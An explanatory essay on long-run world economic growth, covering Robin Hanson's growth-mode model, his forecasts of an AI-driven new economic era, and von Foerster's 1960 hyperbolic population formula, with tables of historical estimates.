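# AI as a New Era in Economic History: Growth Modes and Models of Transition

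## What is an economic era, and how is growth over millennia measured?

World product is the total value of the goods and services that people produce in a year. Its growth rate has varied greatly over history, and nearly all the fast growth is recent. Many historians and economists divide this history into three eras, each with its own main way of producing: hunting and gathering, farming, and industry. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the late 1990s that artificial intelligence (AI) could open a fourth era, as different from industry as industry was from farming.

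In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson forecast a change "more dramatic than those brought on by the agricultural and industrial revolutions". He then wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the printed wording was a bit too bold, and that in his own last draft he had written only that such a change "may" come. He looks to AI as a possible source of this change because human labor is the largest input to an economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that could replace workers, or make them far more productive, would affect almost every industry at once. Cheaper mining or construction would not, because each is a small part of the economy.

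Hanson's eras differ in growth rate as well as in how people work. In his account, only the changes that led to farming and to industry raised the basic growth rate, while fire, writing and computers each arrived within an era and did not change its rate.

### The three eras

For most of the past two million years, people and their ancestors lived by hunting animals and gathering wild plants. Hanson starts this era with about 10,000 early humans and ends it with about 4 million modern ones, so the population doubled roughly every 250,000 years. Growth may have been slow partly because good ideas spread slowly. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, David Roodman suggests that before language developed some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, a better hand axe may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who made it.

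Farming began about 10,000 years ago, when some of those 4 million people settled down to raise crops and animals. Once their communities had grown to include most of the world's people, population and output doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast as before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) points out that farming populations had been growing for several thousand years before the large shift in the world totals around 5000 BC.

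The industrial era began two or three centuries ago. Machines took over much of the heavy work, and most people in the richer countries left the land. World output doubled faster and faster until, in Hanson's figures, it approached one doubling every 15 years, about 60 times the farming pace. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), the main source of historical income data, dates the acceleration of the world economy to the years after 1820, though some places had grown earlier, and reports that average income per person rose by 1,271 per cent between 1820 and 2020, or nearly fourteenfold. No comparable rise had happened under farming, for reasons explained below.

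### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year, and the doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. An economy of 100 that grows 2 per cent a year reaches 102 after one year, 104.04 after two, and about 200 after 35. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, in this case 70 / 2 = 35.

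Dividing 70 by a doubling time in years gives roughly the annual growth rate in per cent. The industrial doubling time of 15 years means growth of about 4.7 per cent a year, farming's 900 years means 0.08 per cent, and the hunters' 250,000 years means about 0.0003 per cent. At these rates, a farming economy grew about as much in a decade as an industrial one does in two months.

The exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the growth rate as a fraction. The shortcut is good enough at ordinary rates but becomes less accurate at high ones. At 30 per cent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth in writing about AI, the shortcut gives 2.3 years, while the exact formula gives 2.6.

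### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same. The yearly increase gets bigger, because 2 per cent of a large economy is more than 2 per cent of a small one, but the doubling time never changes. In everyday speech, people wrongly call anything that grows quickly "exponential". Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) explains that world population, for example, is not growing exponentially, since its growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

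Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate itself rises with size. One equation covers both cases. If y is the size of the economy, then

growth rate = s × y^B

where s and B are constants. When B is zero, size has no effect and growth is exponential. When B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. The table compares two imaginary economies that both start at 100 and grow 1 per cent a year, one with B = 0 and the other with B = 1, so that its growth rate doubles whenever its size does.

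| Year | Exponential: size | Exponential: growth rate | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 50 | 165 | 1% | 200 | 2% |
| 75 | 212 | 1% | 400 | 4% |
| 90 | 246 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 99 | 269 | 1% | 10,000 | 100% |

For half a century the two are hard to tell apart. The hyperbolic economy needs 50 years for its first doubling, 25 for its second and 12.5 for its third, and because the waits shrink by half each time they add up to a finite number. In year 100 the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and it is a property of the formula, since no real economy can produce an infinite amount. (Hanson's article uses the word more loosely, for any sharp break with earlier trends.)

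The best-known case is a half-serious 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and about 8 billion people are alive. The curve fitted the past well, but its prediction failed because population growth slowed soon after they published.

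Hanson describes growth within each era as exponential, with the rate jumping from one era to the next. His main rivals fit a single hyperbolic curve to the whole of history. Growth speeds up over the millennia in both models, so the choice between them depends on the details of the historical data.

### The Malthusian economy

Those figures are based mostly on population, because no records of output exist for most of history. A piece of economic theory makes the lack of records less of a problem.

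In a Malthusian economy, better technology eventually increases the population but not income per person. The theory is named after Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who wrote around 1800. Suppose that farmers in a region find a better way to grow wheat. At first everyone eats better. More children survive, the population rises, and the same land has to feed more people, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest. Income per person falls until it is again just enough to keep the population steady, a level that economists call subsistence. The region ends up with more people, who live about as well as their great-grandparents did.

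Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley, argues in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014) that people between 5000 BC and 1345 had barely more than they needed to keep their numbers from falling. A pre-industrial population with plenty of food roughly doubles every generation, growing about 2.5 per cent a year, as European settlers in the Americas did. The world's population grew only 0.07 per cent a year between those dates, which means it doubled about once every thousand years. Skeletons also suggest that people were poorly fed. Adult men in pre-industrial farming societies were about 63 inches (160 cm) tall, compared with 69 inches (175 cm) both today and before farming, so farming apparently fed many more people but fed each of them worse.

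This evidence is strong that most people were very poor. It is weaker on whether their income held constant, and over shorter periods it surely did not. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same land, as the theory predicts for a sudden fall in population. Over thousands of years such swings matter little, and if income per person hardly changes, total output grows at the same rate as population. Population can therefore stand in for output until income per person starts to rise permanently, which Hanson dates to about 1500 and Roodman to roughly 1800.

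### Building a world product series

World product is population multiplied by average income per person. Researchers estimate the two separately, and both estimates are better for more recent periods.

The usual source for population since 10,000 BCE is a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Estimates of this kind draw on ancient censuses, such as those of China and Rome, and on how many people a given type of farming could feed per square mile. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their early figures, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For earlier periods, many researchers still use three numbers that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960, beginning with 125,000 people in one million BCE.

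Estimates of income start from the work of Angus Maddison, an economic historian at Groningen who reconstructed national accounts, the official measures of what a country produces. He valued subsistence at 400 international dollars per person per year at 1990 prices, a unit that adjusts for inflation and for price differences between countries. Multiplying 400 dollars by the 4 million people of 10,000 BCE gives a world product of 1.6 billion dollars.

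The rest of the series is calculated in the same way. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his essay, Roodman uses Maddison's income estimates for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. For the gaps before 1500 he assumes that income moved in step with population, and for recent years he uses modern statistics. The table gives some of his figures, and its last column shows the average doubling time of world product since the row above.

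| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | World product (billions of 1990 dollars) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 15,000 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 950 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 1,600 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 420 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 220 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 46 |
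| 2000 | 6,077 | 6,057 | 36,806 | 18 |

Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, population grew 260-fold while income per person did not even double. World product doubled almost nine times, and eight of those doublings came from population growth. By 2009 world product had doubled another six times, with higher income per person accounting for more than half of that growth. The early part of this contrast is partly an assumption, because setting ancient income at 400 dollars makes it low and flat. In the table, farming's steady 900-year doubling also looks like an average over quite uneven periods, though errors in the early figures could account for some of the unevenness.

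Hanson used a different series, from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). De Long noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra 1,165 dollars of income per person. He used this relationship to infer income before 1820 from population growth, rather than assuming a fixed subsistence income.

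De Long's preferred version includes a second adjustment, for new kinds of goods. By his estimate, three-quarters of world spending today goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and ordinary statistics capture almost none of the value of that wider choice. He therefore multiplied growth in income since 1800 by four, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. Because the series is fixed to 1990 prices, this lowers the estimates for earlier years. World product in 10,000 BCE comes out at 0.37 billion dollars, against 1.38 billion without the adjustment and 1.6 billion in Roodman's series. Roodman leaves the adjustment out, arguing that goods also improved and multiplied between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody can measure. The adjustment adds two doublings to the industrial period and none to the farming period, which affects any comparison of eras.

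Other scholars have continued Maddison's work since his death in 2010. The latest release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden 2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* provides a single series for the whole world from year 1 to 2025. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 on and extends them backwards with the growth rates, not the dollar amounts, in the Maddison data, so that the change of source does not create a false jump. The series is in 2021 international dollars, so its totals are not comparable with those in the table above.

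### From inputs to output

Explaining why growth speeds up takes a model of production as well as a record of it. Economists begin with a production function, a rule that gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. A common one is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and tools), L is labour, and A is technology, meaning the knowledge of how to use the other two. Double both capital and labour and output doubles, as if someone had built a copy of the whole economy next door. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. Double only the number of workers, and output rises by just 62 per cent, so each worker produces about a fifth less than before. Malthus's crowded farmland is the same effect, with land as the input that stays fixed.

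The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. If ten workers harvest 100 sacks of grain from a field and an eleventh brings the total to 106, the marginal product of the eleventh is six sacks. This limits wages, because a farmer who wants to make money won't pay that worker more than six sacks are worth.

A new machine can raise or lower the marginal product of workers, depending on whether it is a complement to them or a substitute. Substitutes can replace each other, while complements make each other more valuable. Hanson gives the example of mass-produced cars in the 1920s. Cars were a substitute for the services of stable hands and saddle makers, whose pay fell. The machines that assembled the cars were a complement to the people who designed them. A good design was worth far more with so many more cars on sale, so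 designers' wages rose. In Hanson's judgement, the complementary effect has outweighed substitution through most of the industrial era, but he sees no law that guarantees this will continue once machines can do most of the work that people do.

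## How did Robin Hanson find growth modes in the past and project a next one?

Hanson started from De Long's estimates of world product and asked how few constant growth rates it would take to reproduce them. Historians already divided the past into three eras, and economists routinely described single periods as exponential growth, but he knew of nobody who had combined the two ideas in one formula and fitted it to data. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman credits him as the first to study output, and not only population, over so long a span. Hanson wrote the paper in 1998 and revised it until December 2000. The May 2000 version contains the full calculation.

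### A sum of exponentials

Hanson's series has 54 data points, begins two million years ago, and measures world product by the number of people it could have kept alive at subsistence. From 10,000 BCE onwards, he used De Long's preferred figures, including the fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods. For earlier dates, he replaced Deevey's three population numbers, which he regarded as forty-year-old speculation, with two newer estimates that rest partly on genetic evidence. These put the population at about 10,000 two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE.

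Hanson's first model adds up several economies, each with its own starting size and fixed doubling time. A small economy that grows quickly barely affects the total for a long time, then comes to make up most of it. For example, if an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years and a new one of size 1 doubles every 15, the new one reaches 32 after 75 years, which is still only 3 per cent of the total. The two are equal after about 152 years, and after that the total grows at nearly the new economy's rate. Hanson calls each term in the sum a growth mode, and he interprets a transition as a new sector that keeps growing at its own speed even when it has become most of the economy.

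Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that minimized the squared differences between the logarithms of the model's values and those of the data. With logarithms, a 10 per cent error counts the same in 5000 BCE as in 1950. A model with four terms had an average error of 1.8 per cent.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became the largest | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.7 |
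| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |

Nothing in economic history obviously corresponds to the nameless third mode. Hanson thought it was in the model only to make the change from farming to industry slower than a plain sum allows. The fit was visibly much worse with three terms instead of four. The remaining errors looked like swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which the model does not explain.

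For comparison, Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison unfairly favours the sum of exponentials, because its four terms have eight adjustable numbers and an ordinary hyperbola has three. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never systematically addressed how to measure the quality of a fit. Later writers did, and their results bear on whether growth came in distinct modes or accelerated continuously.

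### Letting one mode complement the next

To get rid of the nameless mode, Hanson replaced the plain sum with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the total is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number a, which he calls the CES power, sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. It is easiest to see how by working out the growth rate of C, which is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y. The weight on the new mode is

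y^a / (x^a + y^a)

and the old mode has the rest.

When a = 1, the formula is a sum, and each mode counts in proportion to its size. When a is infinite, the total is the larger of x and y, so the economy switches instantly from the old growth rate to the new one. When a is close to 0, the weights stay near one half each, almost regardless of the modes' sizes, and the transition never finishes. (Hanson describes this last case as the product x × y, whose growth rate is the sum of the two modes' rates. Strictly, the growth rate tends to their average, but the transition is endless either way.) The modes are substitutes when a is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

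Three modes joined in this way gave an average error of 1.7 per cent.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it becomes the larger part | Doublings of world product | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The CES model has eight adjustable numbers, as does the four-term sum, but its total squared error is 8.5 per cent smaller. Hanson preferred it. The difference in error is small given how uncertain the data are, since De Long's and Roodman's estimates for 10,000 BCE differ by a factor of four. The better argument for the CES model is that each of its modes has an obvious meaning.

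With powers of 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, the weight on farming rose from a tenth to nine-tenths in about 2,400 years, less than three doublings of a farming economy. The weight on industry needs about 430 years to do the same, from roughly 1800 to the 2230s, or nearly 70 doublings at the full industrial rate. Hanson finds this difference plausible because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labor, so farming replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farmers with better tools.

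The fit implies that industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. Hal Finney (2000), a programmer who commented on a draft on a mailing list, asked whether this could be right when farmers were already a tiny share of the American population. Hanson concedes in the paper that the farming mode has to include much of the non-farming economy.

Finney also doubted the 6.3-year doubling time, which no one had ever observed for the world as a whole. He pointed out that stock prices had taken more like 15 to 20 years to double until the 1990s. Hanson (2000) replied that in the middle of a transition the economy grows at only half its eventual rate, so the model implied the 15-year doubling of the previous half-century. His arithmetic is correct, but it means that the industrial mode's final speed is a forecast, which he then used as the starting point for projecting the next mode.

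### From past transitions to the next mode

To project a next mode, Hanson assumed that two things vary around the same typical values at every transition: how much faster the new mode grows than the old one, and how much the economy grows before another mode arrives. Each past transition is then a sample of what the next may be like. He says there may be no next mode, because the economy may be approaching limits to how fast it can grow.

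Hanson measures each speed-up by how many times the growth rate doubled. From hunting to farming, the doubling time of the economy fell from 224,000 years to 909, a factor of 246, or 7.9 doublings of the growth rate. From farming to industry it fell to 6.3 years, a factor of 144, or 7.2 doublings. His third sample is the change from animal brain growth to hunting. The largest animal brain has doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common some 550 million years ago, so the change to the hunters' 224,000 years is 7.3 doublings. To project the next mode, he applied each of these speed-ups to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days.

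| Transition used as the sample | Speed-up in doublings | Factor | 2,300 days divided by the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming to industry | 7.2 | 147 | 15.6 days |
| Brain growth to hunting | 7.3 | 158 | 14.6 days |
| Hunting to farming | 7.9 | 239 | 9.6 days |

Using unrounded figures, Hanson himself got doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows about seven-million-fold in a year, through nearly 23 doublings.

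The precision of the projection depends on the choice of model. Applying the same procedure to the four-term sum, which fits almost as well, gives next doubling times of 0.05 years (18 days), 0.1 years, 1 year and 4 years. The last two are slower because the nameless mode splits one big jump in the growth rate into two smaller ones.

The projected dates are even further apart. Hanson calculated them in three ways, each time asking when the economy will have grown as much in the industrial mode as it did in an earlier mode.

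| Model | What he takes to be similar across modes | Date, going by earlier economic modes | Date, going by brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four | Doublings of world product due to the mode | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| CES | Doublings of world product due to the mode | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| CES | Doublings of the mode's own output while it dominates | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had passed before Hanson published. In the CES version, industry has already brought more doublings than hunting or farming did, so by that measure a new mode is late. Without the two doublings added by De Long's adjustment for new goods, industry's count in 2000 would be roughly 7 instead of 9, a little below farming's 7.6, and a new mode would not be late.

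Hanson also simulated how such a transition would look to people living through it. He gave the new mode a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same power as industry, 0.094, which makes for a gradual transition. He had the mode become noticeable in 2041, a year he picked only for illustration. In 2040 the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its earlier value, and in 2041 by 6 per cent of it, for example from 6.0 to about 6.4 per cent a year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the whole period from two million BCE to 2040. Even a gradual transition is this fast because the power sets its length in doublings of the new mode, and each doubling takes only about two weeks.

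### How the forecast changed between versions

Hanson's first public forecast, a short mailing-list message called *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), was much more cautious about speed. He wrote that the economy might move to a faster mode within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the same month he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) in the Journal of Transhumanism. There he reasoned from the supply of and demand for investment capital instead of growth modes, and put a change to fast growth about a century and a half away.

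Hanson's draft of March 2000, whose tables Finney quoted in his comments, used the older population figures for prehistory. Its CES version had two prehistoric modes, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years, so the growth rate doubled only 3.4 times from one to the next. If industry's doubling time of 6.3 years shortened by the same factor, the next mode's would be about seven months. In April, Hanson announced a substantial revision with the newer population estimates. The two prehistoric modes became one, which removed the small step, and by May he had added brain growth as the extra comparison, with a step of 7.3 doublings.

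Hanson had good reason to replace Deevey's numbers, but 7.2, 7.3 and 7.9 agreed closely only after he had changed a few very uncertain figures from the deep past and added a comparison from outside economics. Industry's doubling time was 6.3 years in both versions and farming's barely changed, so the recent part of the model is much more robust than the early part.

Hanson softened his wording during 2000. In May he wrote that it was hard to escape the conclusion that a very dramatic change would probably come within a century. By December, he claimed in his abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time of days might appear in that period.

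The popular versions are bolder still. Hal Finney (2004) reposted one of them, Hanson's essay "The Next Really Big Enormous Thing", to another mailing list. In it Hanson forecast a new growth mode within about seven more industrial doublings, which he took to mean seventy years, and said the new mode would have a doubling time of 7 to 16 days. He also described the change year by year, with world growth of 6 per cent in 2040, 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044, 150 per cent in 2045 and 500 per cent in 2046. He warned that people who waited to see the change before believing in it might have no time to prepare.

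Finney was puzzled by this because Hanson's 1998 essay on capital had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a very broad technology like the computer, so no single invention was likely to start fast growth quickly. He wondered how some other computer technology could. Hanson's argument about labor's large share of income in the 2004 essay gives part of an answer, but the essay doesn't explain why businesses would adopt machines able to do human work so much faster than they adopted computers.

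In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson widened the speed-up to between 60-fold and 250-fold and the resulting doubling time to between a week and a month. These ranges are not quite consistent, because the article starts from an economy that doubles every 15 years, and the speed-up would shorten that to between three weeks and three months. A range of a week to a month follows only from the CES model's doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson also observed that the economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and already ten times under industry, so a transition seemed overdue. Based on the 16 doublings of brain growth, he expected it around 2075.

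### The forecasts against events

Hanson tested his method by refitting both models using only the data up to 1900 and projecting how much the economy would grow by 2000. The four-term sum gave a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. The CES model, which he preferred, gave 22, mainly because it put the crossover to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. But its final doubling time for industry was nearly the same, 6.4 years instead of 6.3. He concluded that the method is more reliable on growth rates than on timing.

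This is an easier test than the forecast that made the paper famous, because by 1900 the industrial transition had been under way for a century or more and the models only had to continue it. A harder test would stop the data at 1700 and check whether the pattern of earlier modes pointed to industry, its speed and its date. That test would have only one earlier economic transition to learn from, hunting to farming, and so only one example of a transition's speed and date.

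Growth since 2000 can be used to test Hanson's model. At the 2020 crossover, the old and new modes have equal weight and the old one hardly grows, so the world economy should be growing at half the final industrial rate. The final rate is 11 per cent a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 6.3 years, so growth in 2020 should be about 5.5 per cent. Hanson's fitted values imply growth of about 5.0 per cent in 2000 and 5.7 per cent in 2026.

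The actual figure is a little over half as large. Hanson himself reports in his blog post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that the world economy has doubled every 24 years on average since 1980, or grown about 2.9 per cent a year. The average doubling time since 1961 is 20 years, so growth has slowed when it should have sped up.

Part of the gap comes from measurement. De Long's fourfold adjustment, spread evenly over two centuries, adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to the growth shown in ordinary statistics. This brings actual growth to about 3.6 per cent, still well below 5.5. The sum of exponentials, with its steady 15-year doubling and growth of 4.7 per cent, is also too high, but by less. The data Hanson fitted ended with the fastest half-century of growth in history, and both models projected that this pace would continue or increase.

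The projection also changes if industry's true doubling time is 20 years rather than 6.3. The shift from farming to industry is then a 45-fold speed-up, and another of that size would cut the doubling time to about five months. A speed-up as large as the one from hunting to farming would cut it to one month. Either would still mean much faster growth than any in economic history, so the failure of the 5.5 per cent figure weakens the claim of precision much more than the general idea.

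The date of an earlier forecast has also arrived. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he first drafted in 1998, Hanson modelled an economy in which computers replace workers, and found that world product might double every 18 months. To show that this was not absurd, he cited the first version of his growth-mode paper, whose median prediction was a transition around 2025 to a doubling time of one to two years. That would mean growth of 41 to 100 per cent a year, which has not happened. But he had said that the uncertainties were large, and a median forecast gives the event an even chance of coming later, so a delay of a year or two is only weak evidence against it.

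A delay of decades would matter more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline and call even that massive. People at AI companies often expect far more. Moll and Imas cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises planning for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. If he is right, Hanson's 1998 median will be off by only about a decade.

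### Two transitions, and what to compare them with

All these projections rest on very few cases. Only two transitions between economic modes have happened, and in the CES model the second is only about half complete. Hanson's third case, the transition from brains to hunting, compares the size of the largest brain with the output of an economy, and he admits the two are not directly comparable. He includes it because, he argues, an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until human-sized brains existed.

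Even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the last three, three cases are weak evidence of its size. A fourth draw from any distribution is as likely to fall outside the range of the first three as inside it. The next doubling time would therefore have about a 50% chance of falling between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, before accounting for doubts about the model or the data. If only the two economic transitions count, the chance that the next speed-up falls between them in size drops to one in three.

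Statisticians call this a reference class problem, meaning that the forecast depends on which past events one treats as similar to the coming one. In the CES model, the brain comparison barely affects the projected speed, but it moves the date by more than 70 years, from "already overdue" to 2072. In the 2004 essay that Finney reposted, Hanson also included the expansion of the universe, which doubles the distance between galaxies about every ten billion years. Brains grew about 300 times as fast as that, a speed-up of the same order as the later ones. But the universe has completed barely one doubling, compared with 16 for brains and between seven and ten for each economic mode, so the regularity in the number of doublings fails if the universe is included. Hanson also had no growth rate for the billions of years of life before animals. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he called both the universe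 and brain eras very speculative.

Hanson could have used other reference classes. Most major inventions left the growth rate unchanged, so judging by all of them, a new technology has only a small chance of starting a new mode. The industrial era alone suggests that growth will continue at about 3 per cent. Hanson argues that past transitions are among the few concrete guides available, and that ignoring the pattern would be as foolish as relying on it with confidence. That is a fair reason to take a new mode seriously, but it doesn't support a date for one.

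With few past cases to study, Hanson looked for early signs of a new mode. If a new mode begins as a small sector already growing at the new mode's rate, some part of the old economy should have been growing at the later industrial rate before industry took over. His candidate was science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. By the same logic, a sign of the next mode would be a part of the economy that keeps doubling much faster than the whole. His example was computer hardware, which had doubled every one to two years for decades. He also cautioned that such fast growth almost always slows once the size of the economy limits it, so although a new mode requires a fast-growing sector, finding one is a poor predictor that a new mode will follow.

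He has also looked for support in archaeology. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he reasoned that if hunting was a single mode, growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. This conflicts with the common view that human behavior changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago. He welcomed reports that people were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had many of the objects typical of later villages.

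These finds weaken the case for a sudden revolution. They give less support to the growth modes, since early and gradual beginnings would also be expected if growth had accelerated continuously all along. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own fit, in which the power of 2.4 makes farming arrive abruptly and leaves growth almost unchanged until after 10,000 BCE. In the post, Hanson instead assumed that farming had arrived about as smoothly as industry. He kept nearly the same forecast, that within a century or so the economy would change over about five years to one that doubles every month or faster.

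### Hanson's later view of the timing

Past growth modes don't show what the next one will consist of. Hanson expects it to come from machines that can do human work, so his view of when it might begin now depends on when he expects such machines. He has long been more doubtful than most people who write about AI that they will arrive soon. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from 2019, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries.

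Later, when GPT-3 and DALL-E, early AI systems for writing text and making images, were in the news, the publication Return asked Hanson for the year by which human-level AI was as likely as not. He answered 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*. He wrote that he was very uncertain, but fairly sure that human-level AI would not come within thirty years, and willing to bet on that. As a student in 1983, he had left physics for AI research because the demonstrations of the time impressed him. He has since concluded that impressive demonstrations appear every decade and are weak evidence of how much progress remains. He instead judges progress by how much the world pays for AI compared with what it pays human workers, a share that was then very small and rising slowly.

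He had hardly changed his estimate of what would follow. Once human-level AI was as cheap to rent as human workers, he thought, the economy could double every few months or faster, and the world would change more in five years than it had in the previous three hundred.

Falling birth rates have since given him a new reason to expect delay. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, written around 2023, he starts from the view that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. If population peaks in about thirty years and then shrinks, the economy will eventually shrink with it, and innovation will nearly stop until birth rates recover, perhaps centuries later. To estimate how much innovation is left, he asked how long a growing economy would need to produce as much as a shrinking one does over its entire future. If the growing economy doubles every D years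 and the shrinking one halves every H years, the answer is

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

If D is 23.9 years and H is 60 years, which corresponds to an average of 1.48 children per woman, T is about 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. The total is 92 years if the average falls only to 1.68 children, and 58 years if it falls to 1.05.

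Human-level AI would remove the problem, because machines could replace the missing people and the economy could keep growing. Hanson thought reaching it in time would be "quite a challenge", and that policies to slow AI down would make the deadline harder to meet. One reader of the post objected that, historically, innovation had mostly made population growth possible rather than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even from a far smaller population.

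These numbers also affect the growth-mode forecast, because it counts doublings, not years. In 2004 Hanson allowed about seven more industrial doublings before the next mode and assumed that each would take ten years. At the 24 years he reports now, seven doublings would last until about 2170, close to his separate guess of 2150 for human-level AI. But he expects the equivalent of only about three more doublings, or four at most, before the great pause in innovation. His figures therefore place the pause before the next mode, unless that mode arrives early. It would arrive early if the industrial mode lasted for a number of doublings closer to that of hunting or farming than to that of growing brains.

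## Was past growth a series of eras or one long acceleration?

Hanson's main rivals think the growth rate has risen gradually for as long as the world economy has existed, because a larger economy finds new ideas faster. They treat farming and industry as bumps on a single curve, not as separate growth modes. In their view the economy can speed up simply by getting larger, whereas in Hanson's, much faster growth requires a new way of producing.

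### The formula that ran out in November 2026

The account of growth as one long acceleration began with a 1960 paper on population by von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their population curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, since more animals have to share the same food. Von Foerster and his coauthors thought people might differ because they can communicate. They suggested that a population that cooperates well enough is like a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger player may do better. Births minus deaths per person would then rise as the population grew.

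To test this, the three collected 24 estimates of world population between the birth of Christ and 1958 and fitted a curve to them. The result was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, the formula puts population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implies a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The table compares the formula with the population figures Roodman uses and a World Bank figure for 2023.

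| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 168 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1500 | 362 | 438 |
| 1820 | 913 | 1,042 |
| 1950 | 2,430 | 2,528 |
| 2000 | 6,880 | 6,077 |
| 2023 | 46,900 | 8,062 |

Von Foerster reported a typical error of 7 per cent against his own 24 estimates. In the table, the formula misses the population in year 1 by 43 per cent, partly because scholars disagree widely about ancient populations. The formula predicted population well for a generation after 1960. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dated its failure to about 1993. World population growth had already peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, and it then fell by half. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

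Cohen also explained that the choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way, which extends to 2032, but the curve was already almost six times too high in 2023, an error too large for that margin to explain. The curve also fails when extended backwards, giving a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

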